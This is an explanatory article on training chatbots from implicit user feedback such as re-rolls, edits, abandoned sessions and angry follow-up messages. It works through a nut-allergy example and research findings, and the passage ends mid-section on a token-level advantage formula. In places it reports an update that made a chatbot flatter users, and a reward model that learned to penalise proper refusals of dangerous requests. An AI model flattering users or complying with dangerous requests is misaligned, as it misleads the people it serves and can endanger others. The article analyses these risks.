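# Training chatbots on implicit user feedback: re-rolls, abandoned sessions and angry messages as reward, and the risks of optimising against it

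## How chatbots learn from feedback, and why developers want more of it

Training on implicit user feedback means improving a chatbot using records of how people use it. People who dislike an answer may press the button for a new one, write back in irritation or close the app. Few of them mean to grade the answer, but the company logs what they do, and a developer can turn those logs into a score and train the chatbot to raise it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on work at Meta, traces the idea to recommendation systems, which have long learned from clicks, views and likes. Chat products adopted it later. An early published case is Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using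 the length of conversations and requests for a new answer as signs of how engaging a reply was.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next word in text, much of it from the internet. This training alone does not make the model a good assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

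In supervised fine-tuning, people or existing models write good answers to various requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template for the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on about 13,000 prompts (the text a user sends). The resulting models were called InstructGPT.

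In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. It replies to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives the reply a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

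In InstructGPT, each round of training ended after a single reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in Meta's current system for its character chatbots, which holds the conversation so far fixed and trains only the last message. Each reward therefore applies to a single reply. If a reply causes trouble three messages later, the training can account for this only if that reply's score reflects what came after.

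### The reward model

People cannot score every reply that a training run produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a number that predicts how much people would like the reply. The method depends on its ability to score replies that nobody has rated. OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage for InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

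The reward model learns from comparisons. Paid raters saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs, one of nine yields 36. Each pair has a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b* to the same prompt *x*. Training lowers this quantity, the preference loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result is the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose *a*. If the rater preferred *a* and the model scores it 2 points above *b*, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the model scores *a* 2 points below *b*, σ gives 0.12 and the loss rises to about 2.13. Training on many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.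 Nie and colleagues still use this loss to train a reward model that starts from the weights of Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The scores also reflect the raters' disagreements. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the choices of the others about 70% of the time. Training on these scores still produced a large improvement. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and it is fairly rough even when careful people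 supply the data.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement given on purpose, like the raters' rankings. Users give it when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, leave a star rating or choose between two answers on the screen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own queries and trained updates to the model GPT-4o on the users' choices.

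Implicit feedback is what users do or write in ordinary use that lets a developer infer the quality of an answer without asking them. One example is a re-roll, where the user requests a new answer to the same message, using a button that many apps label "retry" or "regenerate". Another is an abandoned session, where the user sends nothing more within a set time after an answer. The content of the user's next message is also implicit feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", a request that also implies the first plot fell short.

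Papers differ in what they call implicit feedback. Han and colleagues use the term for a heart emoji that users attach to a message by holding a finger on it and selecting the reaction. This is explicit feedback, because the user is deliberately judging the answer. The distinction matters in practice because few people give explicit feedback, and only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart.

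Developers want implicit feedback partly because it covers more responses than ratings do. Chai asked its users for a star rating on 5% of responses, and some of those users will have ignored the request. Asking more often would interrupt users more. Implicit feedback needs no request, because something follows every answer, even if it is only silence, and much of what users write next bears on the answer they have just read. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections. They found feedback in 73 of the 108 second messages and in 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onwards. The sample is small and the definition is broad, since it includes rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) counted more narrowly and found that the user criticised the assistant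 at least once in 20,148 of 135,901 English conversations, about 15%. That figure counts conversations, not messages, but it still gives developers far more to learn from than a rating button, which very few users press.

Cost is another reason developers want this feedback. Irvine and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT recipe needs fluent contractors to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system, and that contractors find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is to somebody else. Chai's log supplied 50 million partial conversations, one for each chatbot turn, along with a record of what the user did next. Such data costs almost nothing to collect, but making it usable adds some expense. Nie and colleagues filtered the traffic for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and rebalanced the rest. They still found the behavioural data so noisy that they kept paid annotators'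 preferences as the main reward and used user behaviour as a supplement.

Raters' judgements may also differ from those of users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written the prompts and so might misread what the user wanted. For example, a rater can judge the prose of a cover letter but cannot tell whether it describes the applicant accurately. Han and colleagues go further, arguing that the goals and values of a mass audience often differ from those of expert annotators who follow a guideline.

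Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add two motives. User feedback could let a chatbot adapt to each person's preferences, and training on satisfaction or engagement can benefit the business by increasing use of the product. Unlike the others, the commercial motive holds whether or not the user is better off. Irvine and colleagues openly describe retention, the share of users who come back on a later day, as the measure that companies will often want to raise.

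### What one dissatisfied user leaves behind

Suppose a user named Petra asks a chatbot for five dinners for a guest with a nut allergy. The answer includes pasta with walnut pesto. She presses "retry" without saying why. The new answer drops the pesto but includes a korma thickened with ground almonds, and she types, "I said NO NUTS. Did you even read it?" The chatbot apologises and sends a list with no nuts. Petra closes the app and does not come back that evening.

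Chai's dataset records, for each answer, whether the user asked for a new one, how many messages the user sent afterwards, and any star rating. Meta also records whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. A log with these fields, and with the text of the next message, would hold something like this:

| Answer | Re-roll | Wrote again within 10 minutes | Next message | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
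| Walnut pesto | yes | no | none | none |
| Almond korma | no | yes | "I said NO NUTS. Did you even read it?" | none |
| Nut-free list | no | no | none | none |

Petra left the rating column empty, so a developer who relied on explicit feedback would learn nothing from her. The other columns hold plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. The re-roll correctly marks the walnut answer as bad. The simplest rule that Irvine and colleagues tried counts an answer as engaging if the user replies to it, and Meta's ten-minute signal works in much the same way. Either rule would count the almond korma as a success, even though it could have put the guest in hospital and made Petra shout, and would count the only correct answer as a failure. A system that read the text of her complaint would correct the almond row. The log doesn't show why she left after the nut-free list. She may have got the dinners she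 needed, or she may have given up and turned to a cookbook.

Petra is also more forthcoming than many real users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks for summer camp theme ideas, then for "20 more" creative ones, and then just for 20 more. The paper classifies the last message as a second attempt without feedback, because the user seems not to have what they wanted and doesn't hint at what was missing.

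### From the log back to the model

A developer who has turned such rows into a reward model can use it in two ways. The cheaper way, best-of-N, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot writes N answers to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues did this, with N set to 4 in their early tests. The other way is to update the chatbot's weights, which Han and colleagues did using the highest-scoring answer from each set of four.

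Training that changes a chatbot's weights usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which is the log probability the trained policy gives an answer minus the log probability the reference model gives it, averaged over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer.

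The age of the data also matters. On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that the developer is training, whereas a log of last year's chatbot records reactions to answers that today's chatbot may no longer write. Williams and colleagues name two ways to get on-policy data. Developers can release the model, collect reactions, retrain and release again, or they can have another model play the user.

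Companies run an A/B test to find out whether the new version is an improvement, giving different versions of the model to randomly chosen groups of users. Because the groups are random, a difference in behaviour between large groups can be attributed to the model rather than to its users. Nie and colleagues typically give the new model 10% of traffic and the current one another 10%, and compare the two over a week.

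However, an A/B test measures the same sort of user reactions that the chatbot was trained to improve. OpenAI's tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on them after training that included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs ratings, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout ended because it flattered people. A company in Petra's case would like its chatbot to suggest dinners that her guest can safely eat, but it can count only re-rolls, angry messages and silences.

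## What re-rolls, edits and abandoned sessions say about an answer

Han and colleagues propose that a user signal must be common enough to train on, track longer-term satisfaction, and be easy to read as good or bad. The heart emoji they chose is rare but clear. Signals that users leave without writing anything, such as re-rolls and abandoned sessions, are abundant but hard to interpret.

On Chai's chat app, re-rolls, edits and conversation endings all outnumber ratings. Chai Research reports in a blog post on its training method that it served over 70 million answers a day, with about 11 answers to a conversation. Users re-rolled around 20% of the answers (14 million a day), edited 3% (2.1 million) and rated 1% (700,000), and about 6 million conversations ended each day. The company doubted that any single measure could define an engaging answer, so it looked for signs of a bad one, including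 re-rolls, edits and conversation endings. These figures come from one entertainment app, and people who chat with fictional characters may re-roll more freely than people who want help with a practical task.

### Re-rolls

Irvine and colleagues used Chai's record of re-rolls to label each answer 0 if the user re-rolled it and 1 otherwise. They assumed that users found re-rolled answers unsatisfying and the rest reasonable. But a user may re-roll a good answer out of curiosity, to get more name ideas for a cat, or to check whether the chatbot gives the same answer twice. A user may also leave a bad answer alone because typing a correction is easier, or because they have given up or haven't noticed the mistake.

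Chai's star ratings give some reason to doubt that users disliked every answer they re-rolled. Users re-rolled 20% of answers, but only 4.7% of rated answers received one or two stars, while 84.3% received the maximum of four. The comparison is loose, because users who have just replaced a poor answer have little reason to rate it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a re-roll can reveal. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 250 are bad. Users re-roll 44% of the bad answers, which is 110, and 12% of the 750 good ones, which is 90. The total is 200 re-rolls, or 20%, the same rate as Chai's. Of those 200 answers, 110 are bad, so a re-rolled answer is bad only 55% of the time. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

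P(bad | re-roll) = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

Here *b* is the share of answers that are bad, *h* is the share of bad answers that users re-roll, and *f* is the share of good answers that they re-roll.

Re-rolls are still informative in this example, since 55% of re-rolled answers are bad, compared with 25% of all answers and 17.5% of those nobody re-rolled. But they are poor labels for individual answers. Treating re-rolled answers as bad and the rest as good mislabels 90 good answers and 140 bad ones. That is 230 mistakes, compared with 250 if every answer were called good.

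The log contains only the overall re-roll rate of 20%. A perfect chatbot whose users re-rolled one answer in five for fun would produce the same figure. The developer needs people to judge a sample of answers to learn *b*, *h* and *f*.

The values also depend on what users are doing. The rows below, again invented, keep the share of bad answers at 25% and change only how users react:

| Task | Bad answers re-rolled | Good answers re-rolled | Overall re-roll rate | Chance that a re-rolled answer is bad |
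|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed | 44% | 12% | 20% | 55% |
| Writing code | 60% | 4% | 18% | 83% |
| Role-play | 40% | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Factual questions | 8% | 4% | 5% | 40% |

Code often fails visibly when the user runs it, so a re-roll there is good evidence of a mistake. Role-players re-roll for variety. People who ask factual questions often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so 92% of the bad answers in that row get no re-roll. The chatbot is equally good at all these tasks, but a developer comparing raw re-roll rates would conclude that it was excellent at facts and weak at role-play. Comparing answers only within a task removes this distortion, though the role-play label would still be wrong about two times in three. Real products have the same problem. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between romantic role-play and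 image generation.

A re-roll also becomes a weaker sign of a bad answer as models improve. If the share of bad answers in the mixed row fell from 25% to 10%, and users re-rolled good and bad answers as often as before, the chance that a re-rolled answer was bad would drop from 55% to 29%.

### Edits

Chai lets users rewrite the chatbot's answer in place, and logs whether they did. Chai Research takes an edit to mean that the user is very frustrated, typically after several failed re-rolls. Counting the re-rolls for each message could help test this. But users also edit as a normal part of writing, for example to change a character's name or put their own phrasing into a draft letter. Editing takes more effort than pressing a button, so some users will bother only when the answer is nearly right. A yes-or-no field also doesn't distinguish one changed word from a complete rewrite.

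Users edit answers to suit their own taste as well as to fix errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured this mixture in corrections that users typed into real conversations. A language model judged that 47.9% of the corrections should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were matters of preference, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying that it should be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 of the model's verdicts. The proportions may differ for edits to the answer itself, but training on all of them would still teach the chatbot some users' tastes as if they were everyone's.

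In some products, users revise their requests as a normal part of the work. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) examines a creative assistant that can both search for design material and generate it. Its chat users reworded their requests 44.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for people browsing a gallery of search results. A new query in the gallery means that the results were irrelevant, but in the chat it mostly means that the user has seen a design and wants it bluer or in a bolder font. The paper proposes counting a reworded request as a search failure only when the assistant had run a search, and recording all other revisions separately.

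### Leaving

Search companies had to interpret silence from users long before chatbot companies did. They generally treated a search with no click as a failure, although a user who searches for the weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls this good abandonment, meaning that the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search.

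Li and colleagues at Google sampled searches after which users neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged from each query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share that qualified ranged from 19.0% for Japanese PC searches to 54.8% for American mobile searches, and it was higher on mobile than on PC in all three countries they studied. These figures are upper bounds on the share of abandoned searches in which the results page met the user's need. The pages Google actually returned clearly or possibly did so in an average of 56% of the qualifying PC searches and 70% of the mobile ones. The mix of tasks explains some of the gap between devices. In China, weather queries made up 18% of the qualifying mobile searches and under 1% of those on PCs.

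Search engines now place written answers from language models on the results page, which gives users even less reason to click. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed whole search sessions, including video recordings of the screen. They counted 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries as successful, and 6.5% of 5,009 clicked queries as unsuccessful. The study deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these rates don't represent all searches, and the judges inferred success without asking the users.

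Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to tell good abandonment from bad, using time on the page, scrolling and whether the user reworded the query. It classified 68% of abandoned queries correctly, whereas the earlier rule managed 45%, which is worse than chance. Even with data on how users moved around the page, the model still misclassified about a third of abandoned queries. A chatbot log that records only the time of the last message contains much less information.

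The problem is worse in chat because the answer nearly always appears in the conversation itself, and every conversation has a last answer, however good it was. Irvine and colleagues labelled the last *K* answers of each conversation as not engaging, and found that *K* = 2 worked better than 1. In a conversation of 11 answers, that rule labels 18% of them as not engaging whatever their quality, and in a conversation with one answer it labels that answer as not engaging. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that 63% of 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT contained a single user message. The rule makes some sense for a companion app like Chai, where users come to talk, but on a general assistant it would label the only answer in most conversations as not engaging.

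Users also leave for reasons unrelated to the wording of the answer, such as a train arriving or a slow app. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. Logging errors can also make sessions look abandoned. In the creative assistant, when users exported a design after leaving the chat, the export was logged under a new session and the original session counted as abandoned. This inflated the recorded abandonment rate of 59.5%. Attaching the identifier of the original search to the export event removes the error.

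### Continuing within a time window

Nie and colleagues treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content, but the label depends on the deadline. Meta's characters live in Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where people put the phone down and answer later. Under a ten-minute deadline, someone who replies after 15 minutes counts as having stopped. Li and colleagues waited a day before calling a search abandoned, and Hwang and colleagues ended a session after 30 minutes without activity. A longer window includes slow repliers, but it also includes users who return with an unrelated request.

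A reply inside the window may be a complaint, like Petra's message about the nuts, or a request to explain an unclear answer. A user who understood the first answer has less need to write again, so a rule that rewards replies can favour the less helpful answer.

Whether people continue a conversation may not reflect even large differences in how they judge answers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared freshly generated answers with stored answers that the service replayed. Replays were around 24 percentage points less likely to win visitors' votes. Yet replaying the first answer had no detectable effect on whether the visitor asked a second question, which happened only 8.8% of the time (estimated change +0.8 points, 95% interval −0.3 to +1.9). The prompts were short and often assigned to the visitors, so few had a reason to go on. The finding may not carry over to Chai, where conversations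 are much longer, but it shows that a developer must know how often people normally continue before interpreting a change.

### Copying and keeping the output

Pressing the copy button, exporting an answer or downloading it suggests that the user found the answer worth keeping, and a chatbot can log all three. On writing and coding tasks, these actions are better evidence than a reply that the user is putting the answer to use. However, the user may be copying the text to check it elsewhere, or to ask another chatbot what is wrong with it. People who need one fact can read it without copying anything, and an app that records only button presses will miss text that users select and copy by hand.

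Copying an answer does not show that the user has read it. *Academ-AI* (2024) collected academic publications with signs of undisclosed chatbot use. In 58 of them (11.6%), the authors appear to have pasted in the label of ChatGPT's old "Regenerate response" button along with the text. A later check of one of these papers found that 18 of its 76 references seemed not to exist. A system that treated copying as a sign of success would have counted that answer as one.

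### Failures that leave no trace

Users can only react to problems they notice. If Petra had not known that a korma can contain ground almonds, she might have thanked the chatbot and closed the app. Her log would have shown one re-roll followed by what looked like a satisfied user.

Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how common such cases are in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Three language models tagged each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it. It marked 62,557 of 100,000 conversations as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. The most common type of invisible failure was an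 abrupt, unexplained exit. Other common types were an answer to a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

The 79% figure includes conversations with only one user message, where almost any failure will be invisible because the user has no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Abrupt exits are also ambiguous, as abandoned searches are, because a model reading the transcript cannot know whether the user left satisfied. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 94% of the failure labels, which shows that the method is consistent, but neither model could ask the users. Even so, users who kept talking let half of the failures pass without comment, which is a serious gap in any log.

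The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is more informative than the share of invisible failures, because no user saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them.

Failures are harder to detect in some subjects than in others. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can test the answer and often know enough to object. Mismatches that nobody mentioned were most typical of creative writing. Training on user reactions will therefore correct the chatbot more reliably on subjects where users could already catch its mistakes.

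People who talk more also carry more weight in the log. If each answer is one row, a user who has five conversations of 11 answers each adds 55 rows, while someone who gets one bad answer and never returns adds one. Nie and colleagues partly compensate by drawing at least 10% of their samples from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions affect whether people stay.

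## What angry messages and corrections say, and how a model can learn from them

Petra's re-roll showed only that she wanted a different answer, but her message about the almond korma, "I said NO NUTS. Did you even read it?", shows that she was displeased and why. A developer could use it to mark the korma answer as bad, to write the answer she should have got, or to build a profile of what she wants. The developer first needs a program to extract this information, because no company can pay people to read millions of such messages.

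*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described an early system of this kind, the self-feeding chatbot. Paid workers chatted with it and rated its answers from 1 to 5, and a model learned from the ratings to predict how satisfied the person was. This was much easier when the model could see the person's next message, such as "What are you talking about?" When predicted satisfaction was high, the chatbot saved the person's reply as an example to imitate. When it was low, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and later trained on the response. Adding 60,000 examples of either kind improved the chatbot, and adding both improved it most. But the chatbot had to ask for these corrections, and the people who gave them were paid. Later researchers have looked for corrections that ordinary users write unprompted.

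### Six labels for a follow-up message

Liu and colleagues sort every message after the first into six categories. They took the categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. The examples here are invented:

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Praises or thanks the chatbot | "Perfect, thank you" |
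| Rephrasing | Makes the same request again | "Five dinners without any nuts" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the mistake and how to fix it | "Korma has almonds in it, use coconut" |
| Make aware without correction | Points out that the answer is wrong | "That's wrong" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Is there any nut in the korma?" |
| No feedback | Moves on to something else | "Which wine goes with fish?" |

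Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled by hand 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one, and 9 positive messages. In fewer than one in five pieces of feedback, the user explicitly told the chatbot both that it was wrong and how to fix it.

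Liu and colleagues found feedback much more often in the conversations they labelled. It appeared in 72% of the messages after the first in their LMSYS sample and 92% in their WildChat sample. Both figures probably overstate how often users react. The LMSYS sample consisted of conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The 34 WildChat conversations had about six user messages each, compared with an average of 2.54 turns across the whole collection, and users give more feedback later in a conversation.

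Other counts of negative feedback in WildChat are lower. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by a team at Meta, used GPT-4o to sort the messages. Of those after the opening request, about 36% retried the task with some feedback, 7% retried without any, 55% made a new request and under 2% were positive. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 10,000 follow-up messages and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. The negative share in WildChat therefore ranges from 17% to about 90%, depending on the definition and the sample. Praise is rare in all the counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has no practical use.

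Researchers also disagree about whether a further question is a good or bad sign. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as negative, because the answer left something out. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement". *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a message as negative if it tries to repair the answer and positive if it builds on it. This is a published design, and there is no evidence that anyone uses it. "Tell me more about the korma" could be read either way, so it could raise or lower the reward depending on whose scheme the developer adopts.

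### How well programs apply the labels

Liu and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with those of human annotators. The model was right 49% of the time when choosing among all six labels, 55% when choosing among positive, negative and no feedback, and 42% when deciding only whether a message contained feedback. The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, because merging positive and negative feedback into one label can't make a correct answer wrong, so the 42% and 55% can't come from the same predictions. But the model clearly did poorly. About 67% of the messages in the two-way test contained feedback, so always answering "feedback" would have been right more often. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

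Don-Yehiya and colleagues got slightly better results with Mixtral, an open model. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 that the human annotator found. It never confused praise with a complaint, so its labels were more reliable about whether feedback was positive or negative than about whether a passage contained feedback at all. The categories helped. When the researchers removed them and asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. Often it had marked the user's original request.

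Newer models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from the open model gpt-oss-120b and found that most of its positive and negative labels were right.

### What provokes a complaint

Liu and colleagues checked whether users complain because they wrote poor requests or because the chatbot refused to help. In LMSYS, requests that drew complaints were somewhat vaguer and simpler than average. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, they were about as good as other requests. Refusals made up under 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Liu and colleagues conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers.

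The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also the poorest in quality. Many came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewards every praised answer will also reward these violations.

### Training on whether the reaction was good or bad

The simplest method records only whether the user's reaction was positive or negative and ignores the rest of the message. Researchers have also built a reward from the sentiment of the next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with no chat training, on 8,448 answers that users had received well. GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model's answers in 78% of comparisons. But fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen chat answers gave 75%, so most of the improvement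 came from training on any chat answers, and the praise added little. The team then added complaints using KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, which raised the figure to 79%.

Liu and colleagues also trained two models with KTO and tested them on MTBench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has 1,024 longer tasks from real users. GPT-4 marked the answers. Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, barely changed on MTBench and got worse on WildBench, falling from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B improved on MTBench, from 3.1 to 3.9 with LMSYS data and to 5.1 with WildChat data. Polarity labels mainly helped the model that had not yet learned to chat, which fits the comparison with random chats.

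Peng and colleagues kept more of the information by grading reactions from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and discarding the unclear ones. They trained a reward model on 186,000 graded answers. For each answer the model estimates three probabilities, that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is

R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the expected grade. On a test that pits correct answers against wrong ones with more appealing style or length, the 8-billion-parameter version chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%.

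Users often reacted angrily when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model find these cases and correct their labels. There were about 572, or 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred a proper refusal in only 28.5% of tests, down from 90.4%. When the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in 97.0% of tests, up from 72.0%, because it had learned to give refusals lower scores in general. A chatbot trained to maximise that model's scores would learn to comply with dangerous requests.

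### Rewriting the answer that failed

A second method uses the content of the complaint. A language model reads the request, the failed answer and the user's reaction, then writes an improved answer for the chatbot to learn from. In Petra's case, the improved answer would replace the korma with a dish without almonds.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the complaint adds anything. GPT-4o-mini answered some requests afresh, without seeing the old answer or the complaint, and rewrote other answers using both. They then fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral on 20,000 answers of one kind at a time. These are the results with WildChat data:

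| Training answers | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, rewritten answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Rewriting gave the best scores on MTBench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS data, rewriting again did worse than fresh answers on WildBench for both models, and it helped only Vicuna on MTBench.

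The most likely explanation is that the rewritten answer responds to two messages, but the model learns to give it after only the first. Training on the rewrite for the user who wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan teaches the chatbot to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. A reward model's scores support this explanation. The rewrite beat the fresh answer only 9% of the time when the reward model saw just the WildChat user's first request, but 44% of the time when it also saw the complaint.

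Short questions leave a lot unsaid, so guessing what else the user wants may often help. MTBench questions average 92 tokens (words or parts of words). WildBench questions average 499 and usually spell out what the user wants, so guesses are more likely to break an instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one hypothesis. Their other hypothesis is that training on past failures helps with easy tasks but not hard ones. They didn't run an experiment to separate the two. A third possibility is that the rewriter keeps some faults of the weak answer it starts from.

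The Meta team got better results from a similar method. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its own failed answers, and the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer each rewrite to the original. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward. OpenAI's o3 model compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in conversations held back from training. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. A version trained on fresh answers won 46.3%.

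However, rewriting beat fresh answers by only about one point on two standard benchmarks without user histories (35.2 against 34.7, and 51.2 against 50.0). The Meta results are therefore closer to Liu and colleagues' than they first appear. Complaints helped most when the test resembled the conversations that contained them.

The Meta team also depended heavily on filtering. It used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with poor-quality prompts. Training improved the score on user conversations by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. The method therefore relied on an existing reward model to select rewrites, as well as on users to show where answers had gone wrong.

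### Scoring answers against a profile of the user

Many requests get no reaction from the user. For these, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that draws on the user's other conversations. A language model turns them into a profile of up to five points about how the user likes the chatbot to respond, such as a preference for statistics. The chatbot then writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them given the profile, and DPO trains the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

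Users want different things. Among 5,000 WildChat users, about 50% preferred long, detailed answers and 36% preferred short ones. A model trained with profiles won 61.0% of comparisons on how well answers suited the user, while a model trained by the same method without profiles won 52.7%. On a standard benchmark with no user histories, the model trained with profiles scored 77.9% and the other scored 77.0%.

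The personalisation result may be inflated. The judge decided what suited each user by reading a profile written with the same instructions the team used in training, so if a profile was wrong, the chatbot and the judge would tend to make the same mistake. In a separate study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original in 74.0% of comparisons, but they were judging other people's conversations.

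### Learning directly from the message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels, rewrites and reward models. They show the chatbot its original conversation again with the user's later complaint added, and measure how this changes the probability of each word it wrote. The difference is a score, called the advantage, for each token *y* in the answer:

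advantage = log( P(y | conversation, complaint) / P(y | conversation) )

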